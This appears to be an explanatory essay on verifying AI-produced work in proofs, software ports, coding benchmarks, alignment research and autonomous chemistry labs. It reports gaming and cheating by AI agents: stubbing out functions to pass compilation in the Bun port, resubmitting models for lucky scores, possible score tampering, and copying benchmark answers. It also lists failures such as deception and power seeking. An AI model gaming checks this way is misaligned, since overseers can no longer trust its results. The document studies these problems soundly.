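On 22 November the Clay Institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the institute considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians worldwide generally accept it. The same rules apply to the Navier–Stokes problem.

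These rules date from 2000, when readers were the only check on a proof of this kind and two years gave them time to find mistakes. In the Riemann case the Lean and Mathlib communities finished checking in a day. The rules still require publication, and Alpöge's archive on his own website presumably doesn't count. Even if a journal had accepted the proof on the day he released it, the institute could not have considered a prize before November 2028. The two years cannot start until somebody writes a paper that a journal will publish, and the closest thing to one in November was Rubinstein's guide, which still had thirteen steps to explain.

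## Software: checks that are cheap but incomplete

For decades, software developers have had automated checks that take little effort to run. A build server can run thousands of tests on each change to a program and report any failures without anyone reading the change. But a program can pass every test and still be wrong, and the tests themselves can be wrong.

### What tests, types and proofs guarantee

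Suppose a developer writes one function that compresses files and another that restores them. A test compresses a particular file, restores it, and compares the result with the original. The developer might write a hundred such tests, including an empty file and one that repeats a single letter. But the number of possible 1,000-byte files has more than 2,400 digits. If the code fails only on an unusual pattern the developer didn't think of, all hundred tests pass. The tests also don't show how the code handles a damaged file unless someone thought to include one.

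Other checks cover more inputs or more kinds of error, and most teams combine several:

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program behaved as expected in these cases | Every case and requirement nobody wrote down | Writing the tests |
| Type checks | No run of the program contains certain kinds of error | The program may do the wrong thing without those errors | Writing code the compiler accepts |
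| Fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs) | None of these inputs caused a crash or similar fault | Wrong answers that don't cause a crash | Computing time |
| Full formal verification | The code meets its specification for every input the specification covers | The specification, and any software outside the proof | Writing the specification and the proof |

A specification is a precise description of what a program should do. It corresponds to the formal statement of a theorem, and either one can fail to match what people wanted.

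### Porting Bun to Rust

Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. They kept having to fix bugs where Bun used memory after releasing it or failed to release it at all. The Rust compiler rejects many such errors, except in sections marked "unsafe".

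Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, had an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's code into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do this by hand. The account is his own, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

The project had an unusually strong check. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same tests could run against the old and new versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made about 1.4 million comparisons.

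Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One translated a file, and two others, which saw only the resulting code, looked for errors. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, but none of the code worked yet. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and started on the tests. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On 14 May every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged the new code. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

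The agents also satisfied one check without doing the work. When they were told to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had compiler errors with empty ones, which compile if their types are right. The tests would have exposed many of these, but Sumner did not wait for them. He told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed a long comment to justify them, and the problem stopped within hours.

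Sumner also made the decisions that tests could not settle. He chose to translate all the code at once instead of in stages, and to keep the structure of the Zig code, even where that made the Rust awkward, so that his team could still maintain it. He spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before translating the other 1,445. For most of the 11 days, he watched the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running and compared much of the old and new code by eye.

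The port passed 1.4 million comparisons, but Sumner still lists 19 known regressions (things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one), all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, an assertion (a check that a programmer leaves in the code) also updated a list. Zig performs the update in every version of the program, but the Rust translation dropped the line from release versions, so automatic page reloading broke for some users while still working in the developers' debug version. In another case, an agent left a placeholder number in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Evidently no test exceeded that limit, though some real projects did.

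The team kept checking after the merge. It ran fuzzers on Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes that people reviewed. Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, which Willison confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy. But on 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, Bun's users could still get the Rust version only as a preview. The team took longer to become confident enough for a release than Claude took to write the code.

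The port resembles the Fermat formalisation, in which agents also followed a finished original. The old program defined almost everything the new one should do, and the team already had a test suite covering much of that behaviour. A team writing a new program has no original to follow and no existing test suite.

### When the tests are wrong

If a task comes without good tests, someone has to write them, which is harder than it looks. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks for coding models. In each problem, a model gets a real bug report from an open-source project and has to fix the code. The benchmark then runs tests the model has not seen, mostly ones the project's developers wrote for their own fix.

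SWE-bench Verified was meant to be the reliable version of SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 of the 500, chosen because its o3 model didn't consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138.

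The most common fault, in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, was a test that only one particular way of fixing the bug could pass. In one of these problems, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a model that fixes the bug but gives its function another name fails. Another 18.8 per cent had tests for things that weren't in the description. One problem describes a single missing answer in a function that finds roots, but its tests also cover two other bugs that the developers had fixed at the same time.

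OpenAI selected the hardest problems, so the 59.4 per cent fault rate may not hold for the whole benchmark. It found 82 faulty problems, about 16 per cent of the 500. If no model could solve those 82 and the rest were sound, a perfect model would score about 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent.

GPT-5.2 still solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them showed that it remembered the project's release notes. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory.

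OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4 per cent of all public tasks, while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

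Some tests in SWE-bench Pro were so weak that incomplete fixes passed. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, the agents in only 4.1 per cent. The best models had passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks, so if 30 per cent are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and copying may explain more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

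Correcting one small program can fix a soundness bug in a proof checker for everyone. But each SWE-bench task has its own tests, and each set can be too strict or too lenient.

### More changes than reviewers can read

Because tests miss so much, most software teams also have a second developer review each pull request, which is a set of proposed changes, before merging it into the main program. This takes expert attention, like refereeing a paper.

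*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

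AI probably caused only part of that increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and their preferred estimate is a 46 per cent gain. That estimate could be off because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and other methods give smaller gains. The extra work seems to have been real, because pull requests got larger and a larger share of them fixed bugs or added features.

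The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded by having people check less:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

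Among the pull requests that people reviewed, those labelled as written by AI took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did the rate of follow-up bug fixes. One explanation is that human reviewers had been catching few serious faults, so cutting back on review did little harm. Another is that the damage takes longer to appear, since these measures miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain. Both explanations fit the data. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and the gain in its older code was small and not statistically significant. He and colleagues therefore regard their figures as an upper bound for the industry.

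*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides weaker evidence of the same trend, covering between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People were typically less likely to review pull requests with traces of AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no sign of AI.

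### From more code to more software

Even a merged pull request isn't yet software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain survives at each later stage. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from a year earlier. These are the effects of coding agents that work alongside the developer, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

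| What they measured | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 109% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 20% |

With autocomplete and fully autonomous agents included, commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by "weak links". Each stage combines what comes from the stage before with human effort, and if people can't do more of their part, a flood of code doesn't help much. Their model describes this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one input makes up for a lack of another. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If the two inputs count equally, output from code X and human effort H is

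Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When code (X) and human effort (H) are both 1, output is 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output to about 1.21, and even unlimited code can't raise it above 1.26.

The researchers chose the figure of 0.25 to fit the shrinking gains, so it is not independent evidence for a human bottleneck. Other things could have shrunk the gains. AI tends to write longer code, which inflates the top row of the table. A team that releases monthly may put more into each release without releasing more often. MIT Sloan calls human bottlenecks "the culprit" in its summary, but the researchers claim only that their results are consistent with them.

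The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces. New apps became more common in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. The additional apps may be poor, or people may take time to discover good ones. If the second is right, users' attention is the limit at this stage, and better checking of code wouldn't change that. The marketplaces don't include software that companies write for their own use.

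Studies of the same tools give very different figures partly because they measure different things. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States but has raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6 per cent.

Both main studies found that AI has sped up writing code more than the work around it. That work includes both reviewing code and deciding what to build, and neither study separates the two.

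### Programs that come with a proof

A proof about a program could replace much of the reviewing, because it covers every input. Lean can provide one, since it is also a programming language. zlib is a compression library that a huge number of programs use, and in 2026 ten AI agents wrote a version in Lean, called lean-zip, with proofs. One of its main theorems is that for all data d smaller than a gigabyte,

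restore(compress(d)) = d

This settles the question that the hundred tests could only sample.

The blogger at kirancodes.me then tested lean-zip (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). They removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, and had Claude attack it. Over 105 million fuzzing runs found no memory errors in the compiled Lean code, an impressive result for a kind of software that has had such errors for decades.

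Claude found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the code that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. It used the size stated in an archive without checking it, so a tiny malformed file could make the program request more memory than the computer has and crash. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proofs assume is correct. kirancodes.me compares this with CompCert, a verified C compiler. Researchers who tested CompCert in 2011 found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages.

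### Cheaper proofs, and what to prove

Proofs about programs used to take too much work for almost everyone. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from Galois, a company that specialises in such proofs, attributes the most impressive results to years of tedious work by a few very clever people. The researcher who wrote it spent part of 2025 having Claude formalise an old paper of his about programs that do several things at once. He got about halfway and thought it had probably taken longer than doing it by hand. Claude's conceptual mistakes were rare but took up the most time, because Lean accepted the code and later work built on it.

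A year later the results look much better. Lean's June 2026 presentation describes a proof about the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts. The borrow checker controls how a program may share data. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore completed the 39,000-line proof in 27 working days with Claude's help, though he had to devise the new proof strategies himself. The work would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI, which would make him four or five times faster. An engineer on SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptography library, says his team is "verifying code faster than we can write it". These are favourable examples from people who promote Lean, and the speedup for the Move proof depends on an estimate. Still, agents proved the theorems behind Fermat's Last Theorem for about $10 each in tokens, so it would be surprising if proofs about programs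 stayed expensive.

Verifying software takes work beyond finding the proofs. Tools that turn a program into a list of statements to prove have slowed down badly on long programs, and Lean's developers have had to build new machinery to deal with this. Proofs also have to match the code as it changes, although the SymCrypt team reports that its proofs adapt to rewrites.

Writing the specification is harder to automate. The theorem about lean-zip would also be true of a program whose compress and decompress functions both returned their input unchanged, which loses no data but compresses nothing. Lean-zip has further theorems about its compression format, but someone had to realise they were needed. The main theorem also covers only files that the program compressed itself, whereas an attacker would send a file they had made themselves.

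Reading a specification can be a lot of work too. More than 60 per cent of the Lean code in the Galois project consisted of definitions, and the researcher says he would have to audit all of it carefully to be certain of the result. By contrast, the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries.

Some programs come close to that. Amazon uses a verified program that adds random noise to data to protect people's privacy, and its specification follows a mathematical definition of privacy that researchers had already settled. Most software has no such definition. For Bun, the obvious specification would have been that the Rust version always behaves exactly like the Zig one. Proving this would have ruled out the 19 regressions, but it would also have required the new version to keep the old one's bugs. The Rust version fixes 128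 of them, from memory leaks to help text in the wrong colour, and people had to decide that each was a bug.

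## Machine-learning research: measurable scores and disputed judgements

Researchers who want to improve an AI model can measure their progress with benchmarks, though unlike Bun's team they have no finished original to compare it with. They train the model in a new way, run it on a benchmark and see whether the score went up, sometimes within an hour and without anyone having to read the output.

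It is harder to tell whether a gain in score reflects a worthwhile discovery. The gain may be luck, it may disappear on other benchmarks or larger models, or it may be real but too small or too obvious to matter. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of a certain kind of question correctly, and a researcher tries 150 changes that make no difference, testing each on 1,000 fresh questions. By chance alone, the best of the 150 will typically score about 74 per cent. The benchmark may also be faulty, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench.

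### Ten failures with a score to raise

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents a research problem that suits a score. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a correct answer to agree with the user |
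| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
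| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, the researchers chose three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

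A model that starts at 0.4 and ends at 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks. Because the geometric mean multiplies the shares together, a method that improves every benchmark but one scores zero.

The researchers took other precautions against gaming. The agents never saw the test questions. A separate program disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The researchers also held back one more benchmark for each failure, without telling the agents it existed, to test whether the gains carried over.

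Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and post the score for the others to see. On all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on the held-back benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the gains did not carry over when agents worked against a single benchmark, so the result depended on people having built several good benchmarks for each failure.

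### Agents against 28 researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

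The researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people got one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result is also inflated, as in the example of the 150 useless changes, because it was the best of about 150 scored methods. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. This may only mean that research ideas seldom work the first time.

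Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. An agent costs about $4 an hour in tokens, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 plus the GPUs, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one person's work. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that did not, although all 60 could draw on a survey of earlier human research.

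A monitor caught 39 cases of agents cheating among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. This would be pointless with Lean's kernel, which always gives the same result for the same proof. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from cheating. They warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

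In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet had been optimising for that audit, which did not count other kinds of misbehaviour. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, so these are largely the company's measurements of its own models, though the code is public.

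Agents can't work this way on a failure that nobody has built a benchmark for, and they would get far fewer attempts at a failure that appears only after days of work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of the research needed to make AI safe has no clear test of success. People and agents could miss the same systematic errors in such work and be confident in an unsafe model.

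### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions of this kind in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent received each paper's central question but not the paper itself, and the paper's authors graded its answer as if they were reviewing for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

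They chose this method partly because ordinary peer review is unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of them. If the conference had repeated the process, it would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

One of the two papers studies the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other looks for a way to detect when a model that predicts from tables receives data unlike the examples it was given. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of tokens, GPU time and web access.

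The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

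The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the one on personas got 2 and the one on tables got 1. The reviewers gave similar reasons:

- The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, without a good reason for the choice.
- The conclusions went further than the evidence. After a few signals failed to detect unusual data, one agent concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called a "'proof by example' fallacy".
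- The papers added little to earlier work.
- The writing made it hard to tell what the agents had done and what mattered.

Both reviewers thought the agents' starting ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents dropped these ideas after weak tests and rarely went back to them. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours to explore but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper about why no approach works. Both agents finished with more than half of their token budgets unused.

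An AI reviewer of the agents' drafts never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that human reviewers made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide a reward for training, as Lean did for AlphaProof. They also point out that we can't tell whether the first reviewer was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

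Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process, which they disclose as a possible bias. The strongest evidence against these concerns is a second run on the question about tables, which used GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and also produced an underpowered study with no new contribution. That agent had the opposite budget problem, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, but it found a real dataset to work with. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so the result may already be out of date.

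### Proved guarantees for optimisation methods

Some machine-learning research consists of theorems, and Lean can be used for part of its evaluation. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its settings in the direction that reduces its error fastest. Optimisation researchers design rules for choosing these adjustments and prove how well each rule must perform on every function of a certain kind. One common kind is the smooth convex function, which is bowl-shaped and has no sharp corners.

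*A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta, 2026) describes AutoOPT, a set of instructions and tools for AI agents that do optimization research. A researcher first specifies the kind of function and the measure of success. A solver then computes the best steps numerically, which is possible even with infinitely many functions because the worst case depends only on their heights and slopes at the points visited and at the lowest point. Next, a language model looks for a formula behind the numbers and drafts a proof, both of which experts used to do by hand. Lean checks the proof, and the researchers interpret the result and write it up.

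One of the two new results is a method whose slope after N steps satisfies

‖∇f(x_N)‖² ≤ ϖ⁴L²‖x₀ − x*‖² / (N + 1)⁴

The left side is the squared slope, which is zero at the bottom of the bowl. L limits how quickly the slope can change, ‖x₀ − x*‖ is the distance from the starting point to the bottom, and ϖ, about 2.622, is a constant from the geometry of a figure-of-eight curve. Going from 9 steps to 19 doubles N + 1, which makes the guaranteed limit 16 times smaller. Earlier methods improved at the same rate, but the new guarantee is better by a factor of about 1.35.

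A person approves or revises the output of every stage, including the Lean statements, although the title includes "end-to-end". Kim and colleagues used Lean 4.32.0, which came out before the fix for the Collatz bug, but anyone can recheck the files with a newer version.

The Lean proof establishes the guarantee but doesn't show that the method is useful. A neural network's error is not a convex function of its settings, so the theorem doesn't show that the method would train one faster. Researchers would have to run it and compare scores, then ask whether any improvement was due to luck and whether it would hold more generally.

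Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, divides the work in the same way for research on economics and computation, such as designing auctions and matching students to schools. AI agents have translated 20 of the field's papers fully into Lean and four partly, in a library of 986,391 lines. Each paper costs roughly $50 to translate, about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription, and has a short file with only its definitions and theorem statements. A language model compares these with the original, and a person can do the same on a dashboard that records which statements someone has checked.

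Garg says that errors are most common in this translation. He wants to serve researchers who don't know Lean, but he concedes that people who know it must still check the translation. He is better placed to check it than most users will be, since he wrote 14 of the 20 papers and knows what their theorems should say. Lean also can't show whether real bidders behave as an auction model assumes.

### OpenAI's research intern

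AI companies measure how much of their research is done by AI agents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal, chose the measurements and made them itself.

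By mid-August OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since tracking began in January 2025. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the company's computing power had grown too, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

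Agents succeeded more often as the year went on, but they needed help. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning, but this is weak evidence about who did the planning, since a decision about what to work on may take only a sentence.

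An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The success rates therefore describe only research whose correctness can be judged. OpenAI might have excluded tasks like the two that Kirgis and colleagues set.

OpenAI published an update on 18 November under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). These are the company's estimates of how often agents succeeded on their own:

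| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% in March, 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) describes the last row as a 75 per cent failure rate. That probably overstates the failures, because the 25 per cent counts only work that agents finished alone, and some of the rest may have succeeded with help.

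Ease of checking doesn't explain the order of the last three rows, so the difficulty of the task evidently matters as well. Agents did worst at code for serving a model, which should be among the easier kinds of work to check because a programmer can run and time it.

The update also covers where the ideas for new models came from, which no benchmark measures. According to Infobae, the researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the update, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas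 for long. Others said agents lack "research taste" and that people have to review the agents' work closely before running it at a larger scale.

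## Materials and medicines: when the check is an experiment

A researcher who trains a model can get a score within hours, but a chemist who predicts a new compound has to make it before measuring it, and a company that designs a drug has to give it to patients and wait. AI systems can now propose compounds and drugs much faster than people can test them. Even after a test, chemists sometimes disagree about what the result means.

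### How the A-Lab made and identified compounds

The best-known attempt to automate such tests is the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic compounds as powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported the lab's first campaign, which ran for 17 days.

The team took its targets from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystals, and cross-checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind. These databases list each crystal's energy, which software calculates from the arrangement of its atoms. A compound should be stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The team chose compounds that met or narrowly missed this condition and should not react with air.

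For each target, a model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes by analogy with similar compounds, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots mixed the starting powders, heated them, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program looked for better starting powders. It recorded which pairs of substances reacted and what they formed, and used this record to avoid intermediates so stable that they tended not to react further. For one calcium iron phosphate, a route that avoided two such intermediates raised the yield by about 70 per cent.

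The X-ray measurement is the check. Atoms in a crystal form a repeating pattern, so X-rays scatter strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the spacing between layers of atoms. The heights of the peaks depend on which atoms sit where. To interpret the pattern of peaks, chemists use Rietveld refinement, which *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026) describes as fitting a model of the crystal to the whole measured pattern. The chemist proposes a structure, calculates the pattern it would produce, and adjusts the structure until the calculated and measured patterns match as closely as possible. At the A-Lab, machine-learning models proposed which compounds were in the powder, and an automated refinement confirmed them.

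The original paper claimed 41 novel compounds from 58 targets, a success rate of 71 per cent, and the review article *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* repeats that figure.

### Were the compounds new?

Leeman and colleagues, chemists at Princeton and University College London, examined the A-Lab's products one by one in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the campaign had discovered no new materials. Their two main objections were that automated Rietveld refinement was not yet reliable and that the predictions ignored disorder.

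Disorder complicates both identifying a compound and judging whether it is new. If a compound contains equal amounts of two metals, the computed crystal gives each metal its own positions, because the calculation can't put half an atom of each in one place. In a hot furnace, the two metals often spread at random over the same positions, and chemists may have reported that random version decades ago. The ordered version usually adds some weak peaks to the X-ray pattern, but a refinement that tries only the ordered model can still fit a disordered sample fairly well. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) explains that chemists can judge disorder from powder X-ray data only by fitting both models.

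*Author Correction*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, responded to the concerns about identification and novelty. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), their 2026 correction upholds 36 of the 40 reported successes, calls the other four inconclusive, and limits the claim of novelty to materials that were new to the prediction platform. The corrected paper counts 57 targets instead of 58, which gives a success rate of 63 per cent. The team refined every pattern for the 36 by hand and found that none fitted satisfactorily unless the model included the target.

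This answers part of the criticism. The A-Lab probably did make most of what it claimed, but the corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, and that version may be a compound chemists already knew. Calling a compound "new to the lab" is therefore a much weaker claim than calling it "new". Correcting the account of the 17-day experiment also took more than two years.

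Szymanski and colleagues also found no clear relation between a compound's calculated stability and whether the A-Lab made it. The calculations can therefore narrow the list of candidates but can't replace the experiment. Only 30 per cent of the 353 recipes that the A-Lab tried produced their target. Of the 17 targets it never made, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. Staff made two of these by regrinding the powder by hand and heating it further, a standard procedure that the A-Lab's software could not choose.

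### Checks since the A-Lab

Chemists have since built better tools for the identification step. *Dara* (2025) describes a program that considers several possible explanations of an X-ray pattern, the kind of caution Leeman and colleagues found missing. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* presents an AI agent that does Rietveld refinement and could work in an automated laboratory at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where it would receive results directly from an X-ray machine.

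Better refinement won't show whether a compound is new, because that depends on what has already been published. A compound missing from the main database of known crystal structures may still appear in an old paper, much as many "open" Erdős problems turned out to have published answers. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* describes a later project by Prein and colleagues, which made 7 of 16 targets from a database. Other chemists had apparently already reported six of the seven.

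In the same paper, researchers test 34 predicted compounds from three databases by melting the ingredients together with an electric arc. They chose this method because it is cheap and fast and avoids the repeated grinding and heating that making a compound from solid powders can require. It works only for some compounds, so they had to choose candidates that suited it. They conclude that current high-throughput discovery has important limitations.

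GNoME, Google DeepMind's set of predicted crystals, contains far more candidates than anyone could make. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* cites a critique by Cheetham and Seshadri, who found little evidence that these candidates were at once novel, credible and useful. Finding out whether a compound is useful takes another experiment, since an X-ray pattern doesn't show whether the compound would make a good battery.

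### Rentosertib, from design to patients

Testing a medicine takes much longer. One of the furthest advanced drugs that came out of an AI-led programme is rentosertib, from the company Insilico Medicine. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and often kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK that is involved in scarring, and to design a molecule that blocks it. The approximate durations below come from the company's publications and announcements:

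| Stage | Length | What mostly determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the molecule | 18 months | Ideas, chemistry and laboratory tests |
| Safety studies in animals and permission to test in people | 12 months | The length of the studies and the regulators |
| Phase 1 in healthy volunteers, and preparing for phase 2 | 16 months | Raising the dose in cautious steps |
| Phase 2a in patients, up to the first results | 17 months | Recruiting patients and treating them for 12 weeks |

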